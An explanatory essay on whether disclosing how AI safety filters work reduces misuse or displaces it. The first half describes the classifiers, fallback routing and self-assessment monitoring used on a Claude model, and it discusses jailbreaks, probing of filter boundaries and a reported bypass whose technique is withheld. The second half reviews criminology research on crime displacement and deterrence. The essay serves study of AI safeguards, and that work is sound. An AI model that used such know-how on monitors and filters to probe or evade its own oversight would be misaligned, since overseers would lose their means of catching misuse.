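# Does disclosing how AI safety filters work reduce harm or displace it?

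## What are AI safety filters, and what can be disclosed about them?

A safety filter is any automated layer that blocks, reroutes or alters an AI system's response to prevent misuse. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these filters because a model that helps a nurse read a lab result may also help someone break into the hospital's network. The filters stop some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones.

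A company also has to decide what to tell people about its filters. It can say that it blocks help with hacking, tell a user that it has just blocked a request, explain how the filter decided, or admit where the filter fails. Honest users and would-be attackers read the same announcements, so a given disclosure may lower total harm, teach people to evade the filter, or send them to a different tool. The effect depends largely on how the filters work.

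### One request through the system

A security tester might ask Claude Fable 5, a public model made by the AI company Anthropic, to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a machine. Even if the machine's owner has given her permission, Anthropic can't easily check that.

The earliest safeguard is added during training, before a user types anything. Developers teach the model to decline some kinds of help, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how policy staff and outside specialists shape what it learns to refuse, including malicious code and fraud. These refusals come from the model itself rather than a separate filter, though the two can look much alike to a user.

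A classifier is a separate AI system that scores a request or an answer for danger and triggers the filter when the score passes a set threshold. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks run on every request and cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory. A document the tester attached without reading closely could therefore trigger a block. The system can also cut off an answer while the model is still writing it.

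Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block exploit writing, so the system reruns her request on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and shows her a notice that the model has switched. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. Opus has its own filters, and if they also block her request, she can apply to a verification programme for people with a defensive purpose. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no fallback. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic keeps the same model but steers it by adding instructions the user doesn't see.

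Slower review takes place after the model has answered. Two hundred requests for an exploit from linked accounts may point to misuse even when a single request would not. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that human reviewers can find patterns, such as click farms, that no single conversation would reveal. This requires stored data, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* noted that users of Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company began a public test of a system for business customers whose conversations it does not retain. The system flags misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

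Review can lead to a warning or a closed account, and in serious cases Anthropic passes intelligence to the authorities. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for its own models, with trained refusals, then classifiers, then detection and disruption after the fact.

### A layer that users don't see

The tester would know about the fallback from a notice, but she would see no sign of self-assessment, another check that has run since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) publicly introduced the method that October. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude rates the conversation it has just had. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a sentence of explanation. This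 takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems miss. A 1% false-positive rate also means 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, which is presumably why the rating includes a priority for human review.

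### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request for danger, and somebody has to choose the score at which the filter acts. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 requests on a scale from 0 to 100, and 100 of those requests are harmful.

| The filter acts above a score of | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 99 |
| 50 | 79 | 495 |
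| 20 | 95 | 1,980 |

The result in the middle row comes from *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which describes a classifier that catches 78.6% of harmful requests when its threshold allows it to flag at most 5% of safe ones. The other rows and the mix of requests are hypothetical.

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 catches 19 more harmful requests and blocks 396 more harmless ones, about 21 for each harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 20 catches another 16 and blocks about 93 more harmless requests for each. At a threshold of 50, 495 of the 574 blocked requests (86%) are false positives, meaning harmless requests that the filter blocks or reroutes. The share is this high because harmful requests are rare. If they made up one in a thousand requests instead of one in a hundred, about 98% of all blocks would be false positives.

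Some false positives are funny. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a monitor flagged a request for four synonyms for "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay, and a small model refused a plan to "assassinate procrastination". Others disrupt real work. Anthropic does not recommend its Fable models for professional biology research because the filters reroute so much of it.

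A published accuracy figure can hide this trade-off. *Iris Content Guard* compares its classifier with a DeepSeek model on F1, a standard score that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The two score almost the same on requests, at 88.8% and 88.5%. But when both are held to the limit of 5% false positives, the DeepSeek model catches only 46.6% of harmful requests, while the Iris classifier catches 78.6%.

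Anthropic set Fable 5's thresholds so that its filters would block many requests that were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A better classifier can catch as much harmful material while blocking fewer harmless requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each piece of text. With flags limited to 5% of harmless traffic, it caught 93.1% of harmful material, while a monitor that used only the text caught 72.7%.

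Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also states that the classifier still generally triggers on dangerous material, but gives no figure for this.

### How people get past filters

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. Most known jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is far more worrying because it works across a whole class of harmful requests. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale at the end of June 2026, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that making any model fully jailbreak-proof was probably impossible.

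Probing means learning where a filter's boundary lies by sending many requests and observing the results. It relies only on the filter's visible behaviour, which a clear notice makes easier to observe. Anthropic has responded by charging customers for certain refusals, even when the model has produced no output. Its *Refusals and fallback* explains that this is meant to disrupt attempts to get round the safeguards at scale. The charge applies to refusals over biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning. Anthropic measures few false positives in these areas, so honest users should seldom pay it. Refusals over cybersecurity, where mistakes are more common, are free if they come before any output.

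Someone blocked by a filter may be able to switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. How much a jailbreak or a rival tool matters therefore depends on its capability gain, which is how much more it lets a misuser do than they could with what is already available.

### Four kinds of disclosure

**Policy disclosure** means saying what a filter should block and what follows if someone triggers it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes:

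- Fable 5's filters should block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems.
- They should also block high-risk work, for now, even though security professionals do it every day. The tester's exploit belongs here.
- They let through many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still stop a large fraction.
- They should leave benign work like debugging alone.

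The tester could have read all this beforehand instead of testing for it. The same page also lists subjects that these classifiers don't cover, some of which other classifiers block. So even a plain statement of policy reveals a little about what a filter does and doesn't block.

An **event notice**, such as the message about the switch to Opus, tells a user that a filter acted on a particular request. Developers who build on Claude get a more formal version with a category such as "cyber", a one-sentence explanation and the name of the model that answered, but not the score, the threshold or the words that triggered the classifier. According to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic first planned not to tell users about one narrow group of Fable 5's safeguards, but dropped the plan within 48 hours.

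**Mechanism disclosure** reveals how the filter classifies content: its design, thresholds, scores or model weights. OpenAI disclosed much of this for gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier with downloadable weights (Neowin, *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*). Anyone can study such a classifier on their own machine, where its maker can't monitor them or close their account. But each developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard supplies the written policy it applies, so the release doesn't show what OpenAI allows or blocks in its own products.

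Partial disclosure is more common. When Anthropic changed its biology classifier, it explained that the classifier learns from a written set of rules called a "constitution", which is why this family of filters is called Constitutional Classifiers. It also said that staff had rewritten the rules to exempt harmless uses, but it did not publish them. The self-assessment post was also partial, offering a sample instruction only "for illustration".

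**Failure disclosure** reveals that people can bypass a filter, and sometimes how. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is a prominent example. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity filters. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic then announced that the bypass existed and that it had yielded some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code to exploit one, but left the technique out of the announcement. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

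A company can also disclose that a filter was off. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap of about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging.

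### Who gets told

A company can disclose different amounts of this information to the public, vetted researchers and governments.

In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic redacted passages that it expected "would increase misuse-related risk", along with some commercial secrets. Its own technical staff could read the full text, and it promised to show the redacted passages to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Researchers can also submit jailbreaks to Anthropic privately through its programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

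Governments get more access to AI safety filters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to new models and their filters. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Outsiders without such access struggle to check a verdict like that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026 because the filters refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

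### Two expectations

One view is that disclosure reduces harm by deterring misuse and helping people correct the filters' mistakes. A person who knows that the company reviews conversations and closes accounts may decide not to attempt misuse. A user who is notified of a block can report it if it was mistaken, and a researcher who hears of a weakness can help fix it. Software security has long worked on the principle that publishing flaws responsibly helps those who fix them more than those who exploit them, and Anthropic cites this principle with approval.

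The other view is that any information that helps honest users understand a filter also helps dishonest users plan ways around it. Anthropic acts on this view too, and withheld material from the public version of its May 2025 safeguards report because threat actors might have used it.

The comparison with software is limited. Publishing a software flaw helps because somebody can patch it, and Anthropic concedes that ordinary software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. If a repair takes months, or would block thousands of harmless requests, attackers have longer to use what they have read. The argument that disclosure teaches evasion also has a weakness, since it assumes that attackers learn from announcements. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes persistent groups that test the safeguards continuously. These groups may already know most of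 what a policy page would tell them, so the page would be more informative to a security tester who has never probed the safeguards.

Both views also assume that the attacker faces a single filter and decides whether to try it. That report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and with one exception, none of the misuse involved its most capable and most heavily filtered class of models. The filters may have worked, or the misusers may have been content with weaker models that had looser filters, or they may not have had time to switch, since Fable 5 only came out in June. A filter that stops someone on one model may only send them to another. Criminologists call this displacement, and have studied it for decades in burglars and car thieves.

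## When crime is blocked, does it move elsewhere?

At the start of the 1970s, Britain began to require steering-column locks on new cars. The share of stolen cars that were new fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, so the locks protected the cars that had them. But the overall rate of car theft stayed about the same, because thieves turned to older cars without locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types* describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the benefit, at least in the short run.

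Fifty years of research suggests that blocked crime usually doesn't move elsewhere the way British car theft did. But the largest experiment suggests otherwise, and most of the research covers crimes committed in person. If blocked wrongdoing usually did move, safety filters would mostly change where harm happens, and what companies disclosed about them would matter much less.

### Six kinds of displacement

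The criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five forms of displacement in 1976: offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of offence. In 1990 Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth, in which one offender replaces another, as when police arrest a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the customers.

The examples below come from two reviews. Hesseling's *Displacement*, written for the Dutch justice ministry in 1994, covers 55 studies. A later review by CREST, a British centre for security research, covers studies published up to March 2021.

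| What changes | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Place | New York put 100 extra officers into one police precinct. Crime fell there, but a rise in a neighbouring area offset the fall. | Hesseling |
| Time | Detroit ordered juveniles to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22%. | Hesseling |
| Target | New York buses began to take exact fares only, and bus robberies fell by 98%. Subway robberies had been growing by 46% a year and now grew by 92%. | Hesseling |
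| Method | London post offices put screens in front of their cashiers. Some robbers switched to threatening staff through the screen with guns. | Hesseling |
| Offence | After a scheme gave homes better protection against burglary, thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose. | CREST |
| Offender | Rotterdam's port tightened its security. Port employees then became involved in cocaine trafficking. | CREST |

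An offender can make several of these changes at once. A burglar might try a different neighbourhood at a different hour with different tools, which makes it very hard to connect the new crime with the old one.

Barr and Pease called displacement benign when the outcome is preferable to the original pattern of crime, for instance when burglars take to shoplifting, or when crime that had been concentrated on a few households spreads more evenly. They called it malign when the outcome is worse. After German banks improved their security, they had fewer robberies, but some robbers moved on to drugstores and other shops and used more violence there, perhaps because shopkeepers fight harder for their own property.

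Counting incidents misses differences in severity. If a hundred pickpocketings replace a hundred burglaries, the count stays the same, though most people would much rather have their pocket picked than their home burgled. CREST recommends comparing the harm an intervention prevents with the harm it produces, but found that few studies report enough information to do so.

### Why would an offender give up?

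Some theories of crime hold that certain people are disposed to offend by character or upbringing, and that they will commit about as much crime whatever locks and patrols they meet. These theories predict full displacement, meaning that offenders who are blocked from one crime will commit another instead. They also imply that only changing the offenders themselves would reduce crime.

Rational-choice theory instead treats a crime as a decision, often hurried and badly informed, in which the offender weighs the reward against the risk and effort. Suppose a burglar expects to make £200 from a house and would accept the risk and effort for as little as £150, so he breaks in. If a new lock raises that minimum to £220, he no longer targets the house. He moves to a house on the next street if it also offers £200 and his minimum there is £170, but he gives up if his minimum there is £210. Offenders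 differ in what they want and in what alternatives they have, so the theory predicts that some will move and others will stop.

Routine-activity theory gives even more reason for optimism. In this theory, the amount of crime depends as much on how many easy targets there are and whether people are guarding them as on the number of willing offenders. If the targets are removed, crime should fall rather than move elsewhere.

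Germany provided a test when it made motorcyclists wear helmets. Someone who steals a motorcycle on impulse rarely has a helmet with him, and after police began fining riders without helmets in 1980, such a thief risked being stopped. Motorcycle thefts fell. Car thefts rose only slightly, and bicycle thefts fell markedly. This pattern contradicts the fixed-drive theory, at least for this crime. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) suggests that neither a car nor a bicycle offers the same thrill as a motorcycle, and that cars are harder to steal. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and a rational-choice theorist could also have explained a sharp rise in car thefts by pointing out that cars and motorcycles both have engines.

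Interviewing offenders avoids some of these problems. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked 128 imprisoned burglars in Britain what they did when something stopped them from completing a burglary. Nearly half said this had never happened. Of the rest, 43% said they had gone elsewhere, 41% said they had given up, either for the time being or for good, and the others said it depended. Dutch burglars were more persistent, with 72% of those who had failed to break into a house saying they had chosen another. When the Dutch researchers asked the question hypothetically, only 4% said they would give up crime altogether.

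However, people who commit enough burglaries to end up in prison are probably more determined than the average burglar, and Hesseling warns against applying these shares to offenders in general.

Two police operations against street prostitution in London suggest that displacement depends on how committed people are to the activity being blocked. In Finsbury Park, intensive policing and road closures almost ended the trade, with very little displacement. Many of the women came in by train for the day, and they stopped when it became too much trouble. A similar operation in another part of the city pushed the trade into other streets and hours, because the women there were much more committed to it.

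Offenders also need local knowledge to move elsewhere. They know the streets around their homes and workplaces and the routes between them, but farther away they are less able to judge the risks and likely gains. The criminologist John Eck therefore proposed that offenders become less likely to attack a target the farther it is from places they know, an idea he called familiarity decay. If they find nothing suitable nearby, they may give up instead of exploring.

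### When the benefit spreads instead

A bus company in northern England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, including the 75 buses without cameras, so crime hadn't moved to them.

Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits, which they define as the spread of an intervention's good effects beyond the places, people, crimes or times it directly targets. Earlier researchers had noticed it under other names, such as the "halo effect" and the "free bonus", but had usually treated it as a curiosity. Clarke and Weisburd think criminologists were so busy defending crime prevention against the charge of displacement that they never looked properly for the reverse.

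They propose two causes. One is deterrence, in which offenders see more risk than there is because they overestimate how far the protection reaches. The children who had been wrecking the buses knew that cameras could identify them and that some vandals had been caught, but they didn't know which buses had cameras. Something similar happened at a university library whose electronic security system could detect books but not audiovisual cassettes. Thefts of cassettes fell as much as thefts of books, apparently because users didn't know that the system couldn't detect cassettes.

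Making a crime harder or less rewarding discourages offenders, even if they are no more likely to be caught. On one British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell throughout the estate because burglars could no longer count on finding a coin meter in any given house.

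Both effects depend on offenders not knowing which targets a measure covers. A list of the five buses with cameras would presumably have ended the protection of the other 75, and a list of the homes that still had coin meters would have been just as useful to a burglar. Secrecy about a measure's reach can therefore protect people it doesn't cover.

A small amount of protection can have a large effect. When the telephone company introduced Caller-ID, a device that displays the caller's number, in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20%, even though only 1 or 2% of customers had one. Hesseling reports no sign that the callers had shifted to the 155 areas where Caller-ID wasn't available.

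The effect can also wear off. In 1965 New York more than doubled its subway police and put the extra officers on trains and in stations from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies dropped immediately, both day and night. After about eight months they began to rise again, much faster during the day, when there were no extra patrols.

### Measuring the movement

An evaluator who wants to know whether crime moved has to separate displacement from whatever crime was doing anyway. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a measure for this, the weighted displacement quotient, which they developed for household burglary. It uses crime counts from before and after an intervention in a response area (R), where the intervention takes place, a buffer area around it (D), where crime would most likely go, and a comparison area (C), which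 shows the general trend. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing sets out the calculation in *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. With 0 for before and 1 for after:

**WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) ÷ (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀)**

The top line measures how the buffer area changed relative to the comparison area, and the bottom line does the same for the response area. The centre's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains how to read the result. A result above zero means the benefit spread. Between zero and −1, some crime moved, but less than the intervention prevented. Below −1, displacement outweighed the gain. These readings assume that crime fell in the response area relative to the comparison area; otherwise the signs reverse.

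The centre's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies the formula to a project in Lancashire, where police and their partners used enforcement, better lighting and youth work to tackle disorder in a poor neighbourhood of rented homes.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected after, on the comparison area's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response area | 207 | 110 | 213.7 |
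| Buffer area | 178 | 157 | 183.8 |
| Comparison area | 308 | 318 | – |

The top line of the formula is 157/318 − 178/308, or −0.084. The bottom line is 110/318 − 207/308, or −0.326. Dividing one by the other gives 0.26. (The centre prints 0.411, but that is a slip, as its own figures give 0.26.)

The last column of the table helps explain the quotient. Crime in the comparison area rose by about 3%, so without the project we would expect about 214 crimes in the response area and 184 in the buffer. The response area had 104 fewer than expected and the buffer had 27 fewer, which is 26% of 104. Together, that is about 131 crimes prevented, which the centre calls the total net effect. If the buffer had recorded 220 crimes instead of 157, that would have been 36 more than expected, and the quotient would have been −0.35, meaning that displacement had offset about a third of the reduction in the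 response area.

The 27 is uncertain because crime counts go up and down by chance. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) treats each count as a random draw whose variance equals its average. On that assumption, the buffer's drop of 21, from 178 to 157, has a standard error of about 18, so it could easily be chance. The fall in the response area is far too large to be chance. The Lancashire project very probably reduced crime where it operated, but the evidence that the benefit spread is weak.

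The problem is worse for small projects. Wheeler and Ratcliffe calculate that if the areas involved average five crimes each, a project would have to prevent more than 12 crimes for the result to stand out from chance, but the response area has only five to prevent. They also warn that the quotient becomes erratic at low counts, because it divides by numbers that may be close to zero.

### What the reviews found

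In Hesseling's review, 22 of the 55 studies found no displacement and 33 found some. None found complete displacement, and in most cases the amount was quite limited. Hesseling relied on each study's own conclusions, and few of the studies measured how much crime had moved.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, searched more systematically and examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a crime harder or less rewarding. Those evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened beyond the target, of which 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with enough data to work out an overall result, any displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime at the target.

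The 26% and 27% figures are good evidence that displacement isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that diffusion is real, because they count results without measuring their size. Criminologists often cite them as proof that diffusion is as common as displacement, but researchers would also record rises and falls about equally often if crime near a protected area varied at random.

Nearly all of these evaluations treated displacement as a side issue, but a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, made it the main question. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) describes how researchers picked one area with concentrated drug and violent crime and another with concentrated prostitution, and police then worked intensively in both. Observers recorded what happened on the streets there and in the surrounding blocks during more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each,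 so the results didn't depend on what victims chose to report. Crime didn't move to the surrounding blocks, and conditions there improved too.

The researchers also asked offenders why they hadn't moved. Some said that other offenders controlled the areas where they might have gone, and that working there would be dangerous. These answers are valuable because crime counts can't explain why offenders stay. But the study covered only two sites in one city and was designed to detect immediate movement to nearby streets. It could have missed a dealer who moved across town or began taking orders by phone.

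Research on policing more widely shows a similar pattern. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) identified 44 studies of police work concentrated on particular places, such as crackdowns and extra patrols, and pooled the results of 16. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas. In the surrounding areas, there was no significant change overall, though crime tended to fall rather than rise.

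In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, Telep and colleagues (2014) checked whether crime had moved just beyond the boundaries those studies drew. They looked at interventions that covered areas larger than a hot spot (the street corner or block where crime concentrates). They identified 43 studies and combined the results of 20. Crime fell significantly where the interventions took place, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits. These reviews aren't fully independent, because some studies appear in more than one.

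CREST's more recent count gives higher figures for both effects. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found signs of it, and of 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) did. CREST concludes that diffusion is the more likely outcome. But researchers who see crime rise nearby have little reason to look for diffusion, so the 33 studies may be the ones where it was already visible. The 55% is also not directly comparable with the 26% that Guerette and Bowers found, because theirs is a share of observations, and one study can contain many. CREST counted any indication of displacement, however slight, and cautions that many of the studies used designs too weak to show that the intervention caused the change.

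### The Bogotá experiment

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports an eight-month experiment in Bogotá that tested the consensus on a far larger scale. In 2016, the researchers worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to one of four conditions: doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both, or neither. The city took part partly because it expected nearby streets to benefit too.

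Blattman and colleagues estimate that crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but that some crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. Adding up the gains and losses, they found no meaningful reduction in total crime and could rule out a reduction of more than 2%.

In a dense city, some streets lie close to several treated streets and others to none, so the treatment may affect even streets that didn't receive it. This complicates the statistics in an experiment of this size. Blattman and colleagues handled it with a method called randomization inference. They simulated the treatment lottery many times to see how large a difference between streets chance alone could produce, then compared that with the difference they observed.

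Three decades of reassuring reviews may have missed this displacement partly because it is spread thinly over many streets. Suppose a city patrols 100 streets and prevents two crimes on each, or 200 in total. If 600 neighbouring streets then each have a third of a crime more on average, total crime has not fallen. An evaluator might notice two fewer crimes on a street, but a small study could not detect an increase of a third of a crime, and would report a success with no significant displacement. An experiment with nearly two thousand streets has a much better chance of detecting the increase.

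It's also possible that Bogotá's measures were weak. If extra patrols barely changed an offender's risk of being caught, there was little benefit to spread, and other kinds of intervention might do better. The earlier police studies also suggested this, since diffusion was most likely where officers had analysed a specific local problem and dealt with its causes, an approach known as problem-oriented policing.

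The crime that moved was mostly property crime, which fits rational-choice theory well. A thief who wants a phone can take one on the next street, while a fight outside a bar has more to do with that bar. Bogotá is one city, and its results don't overturn the evidence that locks, screens and helmets have often reduced crime overall. But they make it hard to keep assuming that diffusion will offset any displacement.

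### Movement that nobody counts

Researchers can find only the kinds of displacement they check for. Of the 38 studies in which CREST found signs of displacement, 28 found a change of place, three a change of method, two a change of offence, one a change of target and one a change of offender. Place probably dominates because of what researchers measured, although it may be that offenders rarely change anything else. Only about 5% of the studies that Guerette and Bowers identified had checked whether crime moved to another time.

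Pease described a hypothetical case in which displacement is total but undetectable. A burglary scheme succeeds, but every burglar carries on offending, some as robbers, some as cheque fraudsters and some as drug dealers. The increase in each of those crimes is too small for any evaluation, however well funded, to distinguish from normal variation. A finding of "no displacement" therefore applies only to the places and offences that researchers counted.

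Evaluators can miss diffusion too, because they often judge an intervention against a nearby area that didn't receive it. If the benefit spreads there, the two areas look alike and the intervention seems to have failed. Two evaluations of cameras in London Underground stations show how hard it is to tell whether a benefit has spread. In 1979 Pat Mayhew and colleagues recorded falls in theft and robbery both at the stations with cameras and at nearby stations without them. A year later John Burrows concluded that cameras at four stations had driven some of this crime to stations without them, especially the seven closest.

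Weisburd and Green complained in the 1990s that researchers had often overlooked such measurement problems, and thought this was partly because everyone had taken displacement for granted. The danger now may be that people assume there is no displacement.

### Does it hold online?

Offenders often don't move because they don't know the next neighbourhood, it's far away, or somebody dangerous already works there. Online, the alternative may be one search away, and a person refused by one chatbot can open another. Rational-choice theory would therefore predict more displacement online, and the measurements mostly support this.

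Since 2023 many American states have required pornography sites to check that their visitors are adults. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states with these laws to searches in a mix of other states, weighted to match the earlier trend. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose by 23.6%.

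This is clear evidence that people looked for a way round, but not of how many found one. The percentages start from different baselines, so the rises can't be subtracted from the fall, and not every search leads to a visit. The data also don't distinguish adults who would rather not upload an identity card from fifteen-year-olds. If the adults moved and the teenagers gave up, the laws did what legislators wanted. If the adults gave up and the teenagers moved, the laws inconvenienced adults and sent children to sites that ignore the rules, which would be malign displacement.

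Displacement is easier to track on darknet markets, hidden websites that sell mostly drugs, because customers have usually paid in Bitcoin, whose transaction record is public. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, Abeer ElBahrawy and colleagues (2020) used 133 million transactions to track where users went after 24 markets closed without warning. Users moved quickly to other markets, favouring the one with the most trade. Some markets closed because of police raids and others because their operators committed fraud, so this is evidence about the loss of a marketplace in general, not only about policing.

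However, not everyone moved, and the people who did were on average more active than those who didn't. As with the burglars and the women in London, casual participants dropped out and committed ones carried on. Counting users can therefore make a closure look more effective than it was. If half the customers leave but those customers bought only once a year, the volume of trade will hardly fall.

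Takedowns of booters have worked better, but only temporarily. A booter is a website that, for a small fee, floods someone else's site or connection with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019), a study of five years of attack records, found that closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Wider operations had longer effects. After the FBI took down a group of booters in December 2018 and made arrests, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

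A larger international campaign began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the sites that police seized. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide still fell by 20 to 40%, but only for about six weeks. All the sites seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days, and that wave had little effect on the number of attacks.

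Switching takes effort even online. The booters that reappeared looked much like the old ones but drew 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Regular customers had to find the new address, then decide whether it belonged to the old operator, a scammer or the police. Conversations on underground forums suggested that users felt less safe, and some operators left the business even though a replacement site took only a day or two to put up.

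## Does announcing enforcement deter people or help them avoid it?

The bus cameras in northern England protected the whole fleet, apparently because the vandals didn't know which buses had them. This suggests that enforcers should announce that enforcement exists but not where it is. That is often right, but it fails when enforcement is too sparse to worry offenders, and it assumes that they can't find the gaps on their own.

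### Twenty patrols or five

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear used the example of speeding drivers to work out when secrecy is useful. Suppose a road is 100 miles long and each police patrol covers one mile. A driver gains 10 by speeding on a mile and pays a fine of 100 if that mile has a patrol.

Suppose police patrol 20 miles of a 100-mile road without revealing which ones. The fine for speeding is 100, and a driver gains 10 from speeding on a mile. Speeding on any given mile carries a 20% chance of a fine, so the expected fine is 20, twice the gain, and nobody speeds. If the police publish which miles they patrol, drivers slow down on those 20 and speed on the other 80.

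With only 5 patrols, the expected fine on any mile is 5, half of what a driver gains by speeding. If the patrols are secret, drivers therefore speed on all 100 miles. Publishing the patrol locations at least stops speeding on the 5 patrolled miles.

| Patrols | Miles free of speeding if the locations are secret | Miles free of speeding if the police publish them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

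The better policy changes at 10 patrols, where the expected fine equals the gain.

Police with 5 patrols can also do better than in either row of the table by announcing that all 5 are somewhere on one 49-mile stretch and keeping the exact miles secret. The chance of a fine there is just over 10%, so the expected fine is just over 10, and drivers obey the limit for 49 miles instead of 5. In a related argument, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that random crackdowns, which are short periods of unusually intense policing, can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimize crime.

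Drivers also differ in how much they gain from speeding. Someone who is late for a flight might gain 30 a mile. He speeds the whole way if the 20 patrols are secret, because he expects a fine of only 20 a mile, but he slows down on the 20 patrolled miles if they are published, because a fine of 100 is certain there. Secrecy therefore works best on people with little to gain. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. A pupil who finds learning hard may give up if the exam could cover anything, but will learn some of the material if the teacher announces exactly what will be on it.

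In this model, the drivers know the size of the fine and the number of patrols, and the police hide only the locations. Deterrence depends on the risk that people believe they face. A driver who had never heard of the patrols would speed past all 20 of them. Drivers who thought there were 20 patrols when there were only 5 would obey the limit everywhere. Publicity could therefore reduce crime before any enforcement begins.

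### When crime falls too early

Crime often falls before enforcement begins. In *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention* (2002), Smith, Clarke and Pease collected research on crime prevention projects at 211 sites and found 52 cases with enough detail to show when crime started to fall. In 22 of them, crime fell before the project started, which they called an anticipatory benefit.

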